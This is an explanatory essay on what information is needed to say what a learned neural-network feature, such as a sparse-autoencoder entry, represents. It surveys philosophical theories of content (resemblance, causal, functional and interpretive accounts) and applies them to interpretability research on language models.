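# What Information Is Needed to Say What a Learned Neural Feature Represents

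## What it means to identify a feature and to say what it represents

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks by the computations inside them. In much of this work, researchers first identify a pattern in a network's internal numbers, then say what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, positive sentiment, or a curve in an image. Several standard tools exist for the first step. The second step is less well defined because it depends on what makes a pattern represent one thing rather than another, a question philosophers were debating long before neural networks existed.

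### Activations and directions

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. For the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the running total after layer $\ell$ as

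$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where the attention part mostly moves information between token positions, the MLP part transforms each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the total once attention has made its contribution. The numbers in $h_\ell$, like the intermediate numbers elsewhere in the network, are *activations*. They change with every input, whereas the weights, which training sets, stay fixed.

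A list of $d$ numbers is also a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a *direction* is an arrow of length one in that space. To find how far an activation $h$ extends along a direction $\phi$, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results, which gives $\phi^\top h$. For example, the activation $(2, 1)$ extends 2 units along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and 1 unit along $(0.8, -0.6)$. The arithmetic is the same in real models, which use thousands of numbers per token.

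Early work read the numbers in the list one at a time, as single neurons, and some neurons did seem to respond to one recognisable thing. Many others respond strongly to several things with no apparent connection, which is one reason to consider slanted directions instead. Another is that nothing in the computation singles out the individual coordinates of the running total. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A popular hypothesis, *superposition*, adds that networks pack more patterns into a layer than the layer has dimensions, by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues treat this as unproven for large language models, and list cases in which a curved surface or a nonlinear interaction describes a pattern better than any straight line. The strongest claim the evidence allows is roughly that a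 feature is usually a direction.

### How researchers find directions, and what they do with them

The most common tool for finding directions without deciding beforehand what to look for is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that can set entries to zero, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat h = W_{\text{out}}z$. In the standard version, training minimises

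$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

on average over activations from a large body of text. The first term punishes bad reconstructions and the second punishes the use of many entries at once, so the SAE ends up rebuilding each activation from a handful of entries out of a large dictionary. Every entry has its own column in $W_{\text{out}}$, and that column is a direction in the original space. In the two-number case above, an SAE whose dictionary held both directions could report "entry 1 at strength 2, entry 2 at strength 1, everything else zero".

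The decomposition produces a numbered list of directions, sometimes a very long one. Templeton and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The training objective includes no human categories, so *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats how these directions relate to human concepts as a separate question from the decomposition.

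The numbering carries no information either, since shuffling the entries would leave the reconstruction unchanged. A second training run on the same data with a different random seed can also produce a substantially different dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the entries reappear, though broader clusters of related entries are more stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that SAE entries do not give a unique decomposition of a network's activity.

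A *probe* starts with a property the researcher chooses in advance, such as whether a word is a noun. The researcher collects activations labeled with that property and fits a simple classifier or regression to predict the label from the activation. The weights of a linear probe with two possible labels also define a direction. Unlike an SAE entry, this direction has a proposed meaning from the start, but the proposal may be wrong. A probe for part of speech can succeed by detecting word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, and a network can carry information that its later layers never use.

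Researchers use an *intervention* to find out what later layers do with a direction. They change the feature's value inside the running network, let the rest of the computation run on the altered activation, and observe the effect. They can add more of the direction, copy its value from another input, or remove it by computing $h - (\phi^\top h)\phi$. For example, removing $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the activation $(2, 1)$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along the removed direction.

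### Two meanings of "feature"

Researchers use the word "feature" ambiguously, both for things inside a neural network and for things outside it. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams collects examples from two founding papers of the field. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features, which puts features inside the network, but they also wrote of "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but later in the paper they also described features as directions in activation space.

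Recent papers still define "feature" in different ways. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data and uses a separate term, "feature vector", for the internal direction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in a position paper on causality in interpretability, define it as a subspace of the network's internal space (a direction is the one-dimensional case) and leave it to further evidence whether the subspace means anything. They also list four kinds of internal object that are called features: single neurons, directions, SAE dictionary entries and the nodes of a circuit, which is a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour. Barez and colleagues take a position between the two definitions, treating a feature as a geometric structure whose activity predicts some concept and bears causally on it. Under their definition, calling a structure a feature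 requires knowing part of what it represents.

Philosophers of mind have for decades distinguished the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend these terms to the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing. The content is the external condition it represents, which may be an object, a property, a category, a relation or a whole proposition. On a map, the printed lines are vehicles and the territory is the content. The distinction separates two research questions that the word "feature" conflates, namely what a model represents and which parts of it do the representing.

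From here on, *feature* means the internal pattern, usually a direction, and not the property that the pattern represents. *Content* means what the feature represents. To *identify* a feature is to specify which internal pattern one means, without claiming anything about its content.

"Feature" is therefore a weaker term than "vehicle". Williams and colleagues reserve *representation* for internal components whose function is to carry information about something outside the system, and a direction need not have that function. The clearest examples are dead SAE entries, which never or almost never become active and can make up between 10 and 50 per cent of the dictionary in a badly tuned SAE. We can identify a dead entry as exactly as any other, but it is doubtful that it represents anything.

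### Entry 4,071

Suppose a team trains an SAE with 16,384 entries on the output activations of layer 12 of a language model, where each activation is a list of 2,048 numbers. For entry 4,071, the team publishes the 2,048 numbers in its decoder column and the encoder weights that determine when it becomes active. This fully identifies the entry. Anyone with the model and the SAE can compute the entry's strength on any text, measure its angle to each of the other entries, or run the model with it removed. Someone who already has the dictionary needs only fourteen yes-or-no answers to single out one of its 16,384 entries.

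Nobody has yet said what entry 4,071 represents. One member of the team might think it represents Paris, another capital cities, and a third text translated from French. They could agree on every published number and still disagree about this, because nothing in the report is about Paris, capitals or translation.

The example shows that one can specify the pattern without stating its content, but it doesn't show that the content depends on facts beyond the network. The angles between entry 4,071 and its neighbours, which anyone can compute from the published numbers, may already determine the content, in which case the team only has to work out how. Or two networks might share all their internal numbers and still differ in what they represent. Accounts of representation differ on this point, so the example alone is not enough to choose between them.

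Published work already separates identifying a feature from saying what it represents. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes a passage from the Claude 3 Sonnet research that identifies a feature as "34M/19922975", meaning entry 19,922,975 in the dictionary of 34 million features. The researchers describe it as an empathy or "yeah, me too" feature, which is a proposal about what it represents.

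A table of such pairs is an *interpretive lexicon*. It gives each feature a *label*, which states the feature's content in a language the interpreter already understands. Researchers often have software draft the labels from the texts on which each feature is most active. A label can be ambiguous. "Paris" might mean that the feature represents the city, the property of being about the city, or a proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Williams and colleagues, following the philosopher David Chalmers, point out that loose talk of "features" hides these differences. Some features may also have no label yet. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts for which human languages have no word.

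### Likeness, connection and rule

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) classified signs in a way that can help sort the kinds of information that might tell us what entry 4,071 represents. In a text of 1894, he distinguishes icons, which convey ideas of things by imitating them; indices, which show something about things because they are physically connected to them; and symbols, which are associated with their meanings by usage. A portrait is an icon, a weathercock is an index of the wind, and most words are symbols.

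Each type suggests something different to look for. If entry 4,071 works as an icon, we would look for a likeness. A single direction hardly resembles Paris, but a group of features might be arranged like European capitals on a map, with entry 4,071 in the position that corresponds to Paris. The extra information would be a description of the capitals and a way of matching the two arrangements. If the entry works as an index, we would look for a real connection, such as texts about Paris activating the entry, or the entry making the model more likely to mention the Seine. Finding that connection requires records of inputs, outputs and interventions. It also raises an old difficulty that philosophers call the disjunction problem. If Lyon sometimes activates the entry too, its causes alone don't show whether it represents Paris or Paris-or-Lyon.

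If a feature works as a symbol, saying what it represents requires a rule of interpretation. A lexicon supplies one by pairing the feature with a word, such as "Paris". But the word "Paris" means something only to people who know how to use it. In *The Art of Reasoning*, Peirce holds that a symbol would have no connection with its object without the mind that uses it. A lexicon therefore states a feature's content in words that already have meanings. This is enough to tell someone what the feature represents, but it doesn't explain why the feature represents it.

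The entry's number, 4,071, is also a sign, but it stands for the feature rather than for Paris. In *On the Algebra of Logic*, Peirce (1885) classes algebraic subscripts as nearly pure indices because they distinguish values "without saying what those values are". The number likewise distinguishes one direction from the others, and it would do so even if the feature represented nothing.

This scheme organises the question but doesn't explain how networks work. *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026) goes further, arguing that the directional semantics of embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words or texts) is Peirce's indexical signification, now realised in technology. That seems too quick as a claim about features in general, since it assumes from the start that connection matters and likeness doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of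 Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, by 1903 Peirce thought pure icons and pure indices hard or impossible to find, and he accepted that one sign may combine iconic, indexical and symbolic characters. A feature might likewise need some of each: a map-like arrangement to narrow the options, a causal link to fix one point on the map, and an English word to report the result.

The encyclopedia also stresses that, in Peirce's account, every sign needs an *interpretant*, roughly the understanding it produces, as well as a vehicle and an object. The threefold division tends to hide this requirement. For a feature, the interpreter could be the later layers of the network, which take the feature as input, or the researcher, who reads a label. What the later layers do with entry 4,071 doesn't depend on whether anybody writes a lexicon, and the words in a lexicon come from outside the network.

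Identifying a feature leaves open what else is needed to say what it represents, how much of it is needed, and where to find it. Williams and colleagues name four places where the facts that fix content might lie: the inputs, the outputs, the training examples and the network's other vehicles. The interpreter's language must be added to these, since a statement of content needs words. Some of these sources are easier to reach than others. Anyone with the model can measure the relations among its features and run new inputs through it, but the training history is often confidential and nobody can simply read it off the finished weights. The amount of information needed could also vary enormously. If internal structure is enough, the network already contains everything that fixes the content, and only the wording is missing. If a full lexicon is required, a feature dictionary like the largest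 one for Claude 3 Sonnet needs 34 million separate statements.

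## Philosophical accounts of what fixes content

Philosophers have proposed four main kinds of fact that could make entry 4,071 represent Paris. The feature might occupy Paris's place in a structure that resembles the real arrangement of cities. Texts about Paris might reliably activate it. Training might have given it the function of tracking Paris. Or the best interpretation of the network as a whole might label it "Paris". Philosophers developed these proposals for people and animals. Each proposal requires different information, some of which nobody could find by inspecting the network.

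### Resemblance

A dot on a map of Europe represents Paris partly because the distances among the map's dots mirror the distances among the cities. Robert Cummins, in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), and Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, in a 2004 paper, defend accounts of this kind for minds. On these accounts, the relations among brain states have to match the relations among the things they represent, but a brain state doesn't have to look like what it represents.

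To state this exactly, take a set $V$ of features and a relation $R$ among them, such as "$a$ is closer to $b$ than to $c$". Take also a set $D$ of things outside the network and a relation $S$ among those. A mapping $f$ from $V$ to $D$ is a *structural correspondence* if, for all features $v_1, \dots, v_n$,

$$R(v_1,\dots,v_n) \;\Rightarrow\; S(f(v_1),\dots,f(v_n)).$$

If $f$ also pairs the two sets one to one, with nothing left over, and the implication holds in both directions, the correspondence is an *isomorphism*. On the resemblance account, feature $v$ then represents $f(v)$. Suppose feature $a$ is closer to $b$ than to $c$. Mapping the three features to Paris, Brussels and Athens preserves that relation. So does mapping them to Lisbon, Madrid and Warsaw, which suggests the mapping may not be unique.

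$R$ and $S$ can be quite different relations. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each respond to one location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other strongly, so the strength of the connection between two cells reflects how close their locations are. In some models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

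Anyone with the network can measure $R$, but the domain $D$, the relation $S$ and the mapping $f$ have to come from elsewhere. To explain error, Cummins also needs the *target* to which the system applies a representation, which he separates from what the representation depicts. If a traveller uses a good map of Lyon to get around Paris, the mistake is in how the map is used. Resemblance determines which city the map depicts, but not which city the traveller is trying to cross.

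The best-known objection is older than any of these theories. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world, and in 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing. Suppose we have 16,384 features and 16,384 spoons. Pair each feature with a spoon in any order we like, and call the pairing $g$. Now define a new relation among the spoons:

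$$S^* = \{(g(v_1),\dots,g(v_n)) : R(v_1,\dots,v_n)\}.$$

Spoons stand in the relation $S^*$ exactly when the features paired with them stand in $R$, so $g$ is an isomorphism by construction. *Some* relation among the spoons therefore mirrors the features whenever there are enough spoons. If the existence of such a relation were sufficient for representation, every SAE dictionary would represent every collection of the same size, under every possible one-to-one pairing.

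In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) respond to Newman's objection as it applies to language models. They argue that the objection holds only if one posits the existence of some relation or other. They specified their relation in advance, namely which words have vectors nearest to which. They then used it to compare the vectors that models produce for words with brain scans of people who were taking in the same words. A correspondence under a specified relation can fail, but this one partly succeeded. After they fitted an alignment on about 950 data points, the correct word was among the ten nearest candidates up to about a quarter of the time, compared with less than one per cent by chance.

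Naming the relation is a good answer to Newman because it rules out $S^*$ and other ad hoc relations. But it doesn't show that the match gives the vectors their content, and a match between a model and a brain doesn't establish what either of them represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes the same objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models converge on similar internal geometry because they all approximate one underlying reality. If two models organise their inputs alike, we still can't tell from that what a given state stands for.

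A correspondence can also be a by-product of another correspondence. Suppose the distances among a model's vectors for "turquoise", "navy" and "olive" mirror the similarities among the colours. Williams points out that the model may only be using a match between its vectors and the statistics of colour words. Those statistics mirror the similarities among the colours because people who see colours wrote the texts, so the vectors mirror them too.

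Li and colleagues mention a further requirement, that the system must use the relations, and trace it to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, divides this requirement into two conditions.

*Causal sensitivity* means that later processing responds to the internal relation itself. Suppose that neurons differ slightly in hue, and that these differences happen to mirror some relation in a person's surroundings. The hues still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to those differences. Relations among activations can meet this condition. In one experiment, adding a single vector often changed a language model's answer from a country to its capital, which suggests to Williams that some models compute with offsets between points in activation space.

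*Success relevance* means that the system does better at its task the more closely its internal structure matches the external one. Distances among activation patterns in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to all the distances among its activation patterns, the asteroids would not help explain how the frog gets food.

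These conditions make the resemblance account much more plausible, but applying it now requires more information. Besides a domain and a named relation, one needs evidence about later processing, which can be gathered inside the network, and a standard of success. That standard has to come from outside the network, because success depends on the task, and the angles between features don't specify the task.

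### Causes, and what the frog sees

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer's reading carries information about temperature. In the 1980s the philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on relations like these. On his strict definition, a signal carries the information that something is a fly only if it is certain to be a fly, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that information in this sense cannot be false, so if content were simply information, nothing could ever misrepresent. They note that looser notions of information may avoid this problem. They also think that if representing is a matter of carrying information, language models face no special barrier to representing the world.

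On the simplest causal account, a state represents, roughly, whatever reliably causes it. Applying this account requires a record of inputs and the activations they produce, which anyone who can run the model can collect. This information is easier to collect than what any other account requires, but it is difficult to determine a single content from the record.

The standard example is a frog. In 1959 Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts described fibres in the frog's optic nerve that respond when a small dark object moves through part of the visual field. Suppose such an object sets off state $F$ in the frog's brain, and $F$ makes the frog snap. In a pond the object is usually a fly, but it may also be a bee or a lead pellet that an experimenter flicks past.

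If $F$ represents whatever reliably causes it, then its content is not *fly* but *fly or pellet*, because pellets of the right size cause $F$ as reliably as flies do. A frog that snaps at a pellet has then made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to every other cause, so the frog can never be wrong about anything, and $F$ is only an effect of its causes. Millière and Buckner (2026), who use bees as their example in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, take this lack of error to show why a theory of content must explain error.

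The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Taking the most frequent cause as the content doesn't solve it. In a laboratory where most of the moving specks are pellets, the most common cause of $F$ is a pellet, yet it would be strange if moving the frog indoors changed what $F$ represents. An animal's alarm state may respond to wind in the grass a hundred times for every fox and still be about foxes. Each causal chain also contains several possible contents. As Landau and Keren explain, a state that responds to dogs responds equally to the light that dogs reflect and to the image on the retina, so reliable causation doesn't determine that the state represents the dog.

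*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, applies the problem to neural networks. Suppose a direction usually activates for horses but also activates for a cow seen at night. A researcher who looks only at correlations will conclude that the direction represents several things. But it might represent only horses, and the network misrepresents the cow as a horse. Our team has to choose between the same two interpretations of entry 4,071 because of the texts about Lyon.

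Dretske's first solution was to count only the causes that operate during a learning period. A teacher makes sure that the state responds to the right things during this period, which fixes its content, so later activations can be errors. Fodor objected that no principled line separates learning from later use, and that a pellet would have caused the state during the learning period if one had been present. The first objection often doesn't apply to a neural network, because training stops and the weights then stay fixed. The second still applies, because a Lyon text that was not in the training data would have activated entry 4,071 if it had been presented during training.

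Fodor's own solution, *asymmetric dependence*, compares the causal links. Suppose horses cause a person to think "horse", and cows at night sometimes do as well. Cows that look like horses wouldn't prompt the thought if horses didn't, but horses would still prompt it even if better lighting stopped cows from doing so. Because the dependence runs only one way, the thought is about horses, and having it in response to a cow is a mistake.

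In the frog's case, flies and pellets both reach $F$ through the same small dark moving image. Any change to the eye that stops the frog responding to one also stops it responding to the other, so neither link depends on the other in the way Fodor needs. Both depend on the link from small dark moving things to $F$. That makes *small dark moving thing* the content, with the awkward result that a frog that swallows a pellet has represented it correctly. Fodor was willing to accept roughly this for frogs. More generally, the theory depends on what would happen if a causal link were missing, and there are many ways to remove one. A researcher could edit a network's weights until texts about Paris no longer activate entry 4,071, and then check whether texts about Lyon still do. Some edits would probably stop both kinds of text from activating it, and others only one. Fodor's theory doesn't determine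 which edit is the right one, and it's hard to see how to choose without already having a view about what the feature represents.

### Functions from history and functions from use

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan asks what the state is *for*. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived and left descendants with hearts, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product. A heart that stops still has that function, so we can say it has failed.

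The same reasoning applies to the frog. Ancestral frogs benefited from snapping at small dark moving things because those things were mostly flies, and this helps explain why frogs still snap. The occasional pellet does not help explain it. So the function of $F$ is to track flies, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error, no matter how reliably pellets trigger snapping. Selection thus rules out many of the alternatives that causation alone does not.

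Selection history doesn't rule out every candidate content. The flies that ancestral frogs ate were all food, so their history can't show whether being a fly or being food mattered. Fodor pressed this point against Millikan, and defenders of functional accounts still disagree about the frog. Millikan looks at the systems that *consume* the state, here the tongue and the stomach, and concludes that $F$ represents frog food. Karen Neander looks at the system that *produces* it and concludes that $F$ represents something small, dark and moving. The pellet is therefore an error on Millikan's account but not on Neander's, though on hers a damaged retina could still cause one.

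For a neural network, the obvious source of function is training. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) holds that three processes can confer functions: natural selection, helping an individual survive, and learning from feedback. In each, some outcomes of a behaviour help to explain why the behaviour persists, and those outcomes count as successes. What entry 4,071 represents would then depend on which property of the training texts explains why training kept this direction and the later layers' use of it. If the direction reduced the model's prediction errors only on texts about Paris, activating on Lyon is an error. If it also helped with Lyon and Marseille, its content is something broader, like *French city*.

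The relevant history is the model's, not the SAE's. SAE training selected entry 4,071 because it helped to rebuild activations, which doesn't show what the direction did for the model. A researcher with the training data and enough computing power could retrain the model without the Lyon texts and see whether a similar direction develops.

A commenter on the *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* dialogue doubts that history determines what counts as an error, since we can be mistaken about whether something is a star or a comet even though the difference never mattered to our ancestors' survival. The commenter suggests looking at predictions instead. If a person who sees a cow at night confidently expects a flashlight to show a horse, the person was wrong. If the person expects brown fur or black-and-white spots with equal confidence, the state may just mean "horse or cow at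 night". An advantage of this proposal is that a researcher can test it on the finished network. However, it explains the content of one state by the content of another, the prediction, which also needs explaining. A language model's final predictions concern the next token, so the proposal gives a clear account of mistakes about text, but it is much less clear how it would account for mistakes about horses.

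The philosopher Donald Davidson raised the most famous objection to historical accounts in 1987. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. The copy, Swampman, greets the man's friends by name, and nobody could tell him from the original. But he has no evolutionary ancestry and has never learned anything, so on a purely historical account his internal states represent nothing.

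Shea accepts part of this conclusion. According to Landau and Keren, he grants that a newly formed Swampman's states would have no settled content, but adds that they would start to acquire it as soon as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results. This softens the objection by making the lack of content temporary, but content still depends on history. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained language model. The two files would be identical and give the same answers, yet on a historical account only the trained model's features would have content. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, because its weights result from the original's training.

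*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics (2026)*, a conference abstract, proposes to drop training history. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from a thing's causal history.) The abstract argues that because AI systems are artifacts, their functions can come from what people intend to do with them. If people design, deploy or use a system to answer factual questions, then that is its *deployment function*, even if its training only rewarded next-token prediction. A component gets its function from what it contributes to the system's deployment function.

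According to the abstract, engineers can give functions to components they know nothing about. Its example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and that was enough to give the minerals the function of forming plates. In the same way, entry 4,071 could have the function of carrying information about Paris in a system that people use for geography questions, and it would misrepresent whenever it failed to do so.

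Both kinds of function allow for error. The abstract argues for deployment functions because interpretability researchers mostly want to explain how a model performs, or fails, at what people now use it for. Information about deployment is also easier to get, since one can ask the users. But content can then vary while the weights stay the same. If one customer uses a model for geography lessons and another uses it to write novels in which Lyon is the capital of France, the same feature could represent different things for each of them. That seems acceptable for explaining performance on a given task, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped that a feature's content was a fact about the network alone.

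### The best interpretation of the whole

In the 1970s, Davidson and David Lewis started from the whole system rather than its parts. They built on a thought experiment in W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), in which a linguist tries to interpret an unknown language without a dictionary and can observe only what its speakers say and do, and when. In Davidson's version, the interpreter assigns meanings to all the words at once, choosing the assignment on which the speakers are mostly right about their surroundings and mostly consistent with themselves and each other. This policy is called *charity*. A word's content is whatever the best overall assignment gives it, so no word has content by itself.

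An interpretive lexicon for a network would then be judged as a whole. "Paris" is the right label for entry 4,071 if the complete lexicon that contains it makes better sense of the network than any rival lexicon does. This gives another way to treat Lyon as an error. An interpreter may accept a few errors at entry 4,071 if doing so keeps the rest of the lexicon simple, for example because the label "capital of" on another feature then explains what later layers do when both features are active. The interpreter needs to know the network's behaviour over a wide range of inputs, and also needs proposed labels for all the other features and some standard for what makes an interpretation the best one, but doesn't need the training history.

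Philosophers who take this approach to language models have mostly applied it to whole systems. According to Millière and Buckner's survey, Lederman and Mahowald hold that a model has beliefs and intentions if attributing them gives the most tractable explanation of its behaviour. Cappelen and Dever argue that observing a chatbot answer questions justifies attributing to it the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes, without examining its internal workings. Interpreting individual features is more demanding, because two lexicons might explain a model's conversation equally well but assign different meanings to the same feature. The best lexicon would therefore also have to explain the steps inside the network.

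Quine thought that even perfect evidence would not pick out a best interpretation. In his example, a linguist hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past and translates it as "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" would fit just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one. Asking "is this the same gavagai as that?" won't help, because the linguist also has to translate "the same as", and can adjust that translation to fit either reading.

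We can do this systematically to a lexicon. Suppose we swap the labels of entry 4,071, "Paris", and the feature labeled "Lyon", then change every property label to compensate. We call Paris and Lyon each other's partners, and treat every other city as its own partner. The feature labeled *capital of France* is now labeled *city whose partner is the capital of France*. "Lyon is a city whose partner is the capital of France" is true exactly when "Paris is the capital of France" is true. If we relabel the whole table this way, every statement that was true before is still true. Newman did the same with the spoons, starting with an arbitrary pairing and defining the properties to fit it.

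Lewis replied in 1983 and 1984 that some properties are better candidates for being meant than others. Being green is a more *natural* property than being "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. According to Lewis, the correct interpretation is the one with the best combination of fit to the evidence and naturalness of the contents it assigns. *Capital of France* is a better candidate than *city whose partner is the capital of France*, because we would have to explain the second in terms of the first. The same consideration counts against Newman's $S^*$, since nothing unites the spoons standing in that relation except the list of pairs we used to define it.

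This seems like common sense about the swapped lexicon, but the interpreter also needs a ranking of properties, which isn't in the network. Lewis took the perfectly natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, and counted others as less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. Definitions of Paris and of the Paris metropolitan area in terms of particles would both be enormously long, so the ranking gives little practical help in choosing between them. It could also mislead, because if a network uses categories that cut across the ones people find natural, a strong preference for natural contents will produce tidy labels that are wrong.

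### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding's approach is to collect requirements that many of these theories share and turn them into tests. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, considers a system $S$ that performs a task $D$, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The earlier part of the system turns an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and the later part turns $h(s)$ into an output. The question is whether the pattern of activations over all the inputs, $h(D)$, represents some property $Z$ of those inputs, such as a word's part of speech. Harding proposes three criteria:

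- *Information*: $h(D)$ bears information about $Z$.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform $D$.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for $h(s)$ to misrepresent $Z$ for some input $s$.

One of her examples concerns BERT, a language model from 2018, further trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. For this to be true, BERT's activations must carry information about parts of speech, its classification of the sentence must depend on that information, and it must be possible for the information to be wrong about "waltzes". The first two criteria are needed for success at the task, and the third is included to help explain failure.

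Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions. Supporters of different accounts can adapt them, including those who side with Neander about producers and those who side with Millikan about consumers. In practice, researchers test for information with probes and for use with interventions. The criteria test a proposed content $Z$ that the researcher has chosen beforehand, and Harding also stipulates the task. As Millière and Buckner point out, passing the tests for information and use doesn't show that an activation can be correct or incorrect. Showing this requires a theory of what the activation is supposed to do, usually one that appeals to a history of selection.

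*Representation in large language models (2025)* leaves out the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself, so a test for whether something is a representation does not need it. The paper also objects to tying representation to one task, because that makes attributions less general and less explanatory. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) keep counterparts of the other two criteria but find misrepresentation redundant for their purpose of detecting beliefs.

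A researcher may well be able to establish that a feature represents something without discussing error, but deciding what it represents is a separate question. Entry 4,071, for example, could carry information about Paris and about Paris-or-Lyon, and the model could use both. If the entry activates on a text about Lyon, it is wrong if it represents Paris and right if it represents Paris-or-Lyon. Choosing between these labels therefore requires a standard of error, whether or not the official criteria for representation include one.

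### Can a model trained only on text represent more than text?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what language means. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and over time it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer one of the islanders, much as the other would have. The islander writes about coconuts and gets sensible replies, but the octopus has never come across a coconut and has nothing that connects the signal to the fruit. Bender and Koller think a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

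If that is right, we could say at most that entry 4,071 represents the word "Paris" or the contexts in which that word appears. The causal account could avoid this conclusion, because coconuts cause people to write "coconut" and those texts shape the model, which links the fruit indirectly to the feature. Williams doubts that this link is reliable enough, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past, imaginary or false. Millière and Buckner are more willing to grant the causal link. They think function is the harder problem, because next-token prediction, on the face of it, selects internal states for their usefulness in predicting text and not for tracking the world.

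Williams's answer depends on how a model's training defines success. In *pre-training*, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights according to how far the prediction was from the token that came next. This process does not penalize the most likely continuation of a sentence for being false. Many models then go through *fine-tuning* with human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores become the reward for further training. Reviewers may prefer helpful and honest answers, so an answer can score lower because it is false, and success after fine-tuning can therefore include getting the facts right.

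Williams illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but people keep writing "Warsaw" for a while because hardly anyone has heard about the move. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, but fails if its task is to name the capital.

The task alone doesn't settle what the features represent. A purely pre-trained model might use an accurate internal map of countries and capitals as a step towards predicting text. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capital and then move away from it. A fine-tuned model might rely on word statistics instead. Telling these cases apart requires examples where the real capital differs from the city most often mentioned with the country. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so a researcher could shift the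 model's geometry towards the real capitals or towards the common word pairs, and see which change improves its performance on its training objective.

Human feedback may not select for truth. Reviewers reward what they believe, so where they share a mistake, the training rewards it too. Asking whether fine-tuning selects for *true* or for *convincing to reviewers* is like asking whether the frog's signal represents flies or food. Even so, the reviewers' beliefs are about Warsaw rather than the word "Warsaw", so their feedback gives the model a connection to the world that the octopus didn't have from the signals alone.

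Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, rejects this strategy. He argues that functional accounts became credible by explaining animals without language, which natural selection shaped for tasks like feeding and fleeing, and that they lose their explanatory force for systems whose training selects for adequate language. In his view, words are connected to the world by an organism's concerned encounter with it, and language can only coordinate with that connection. Millière and Buckner hold instead that whether a system represents the world depends entirely on what its learning history selects for. A camera or a robot body is then neither necessary nor sufficient, which they admit is perhaps counterintuitive.

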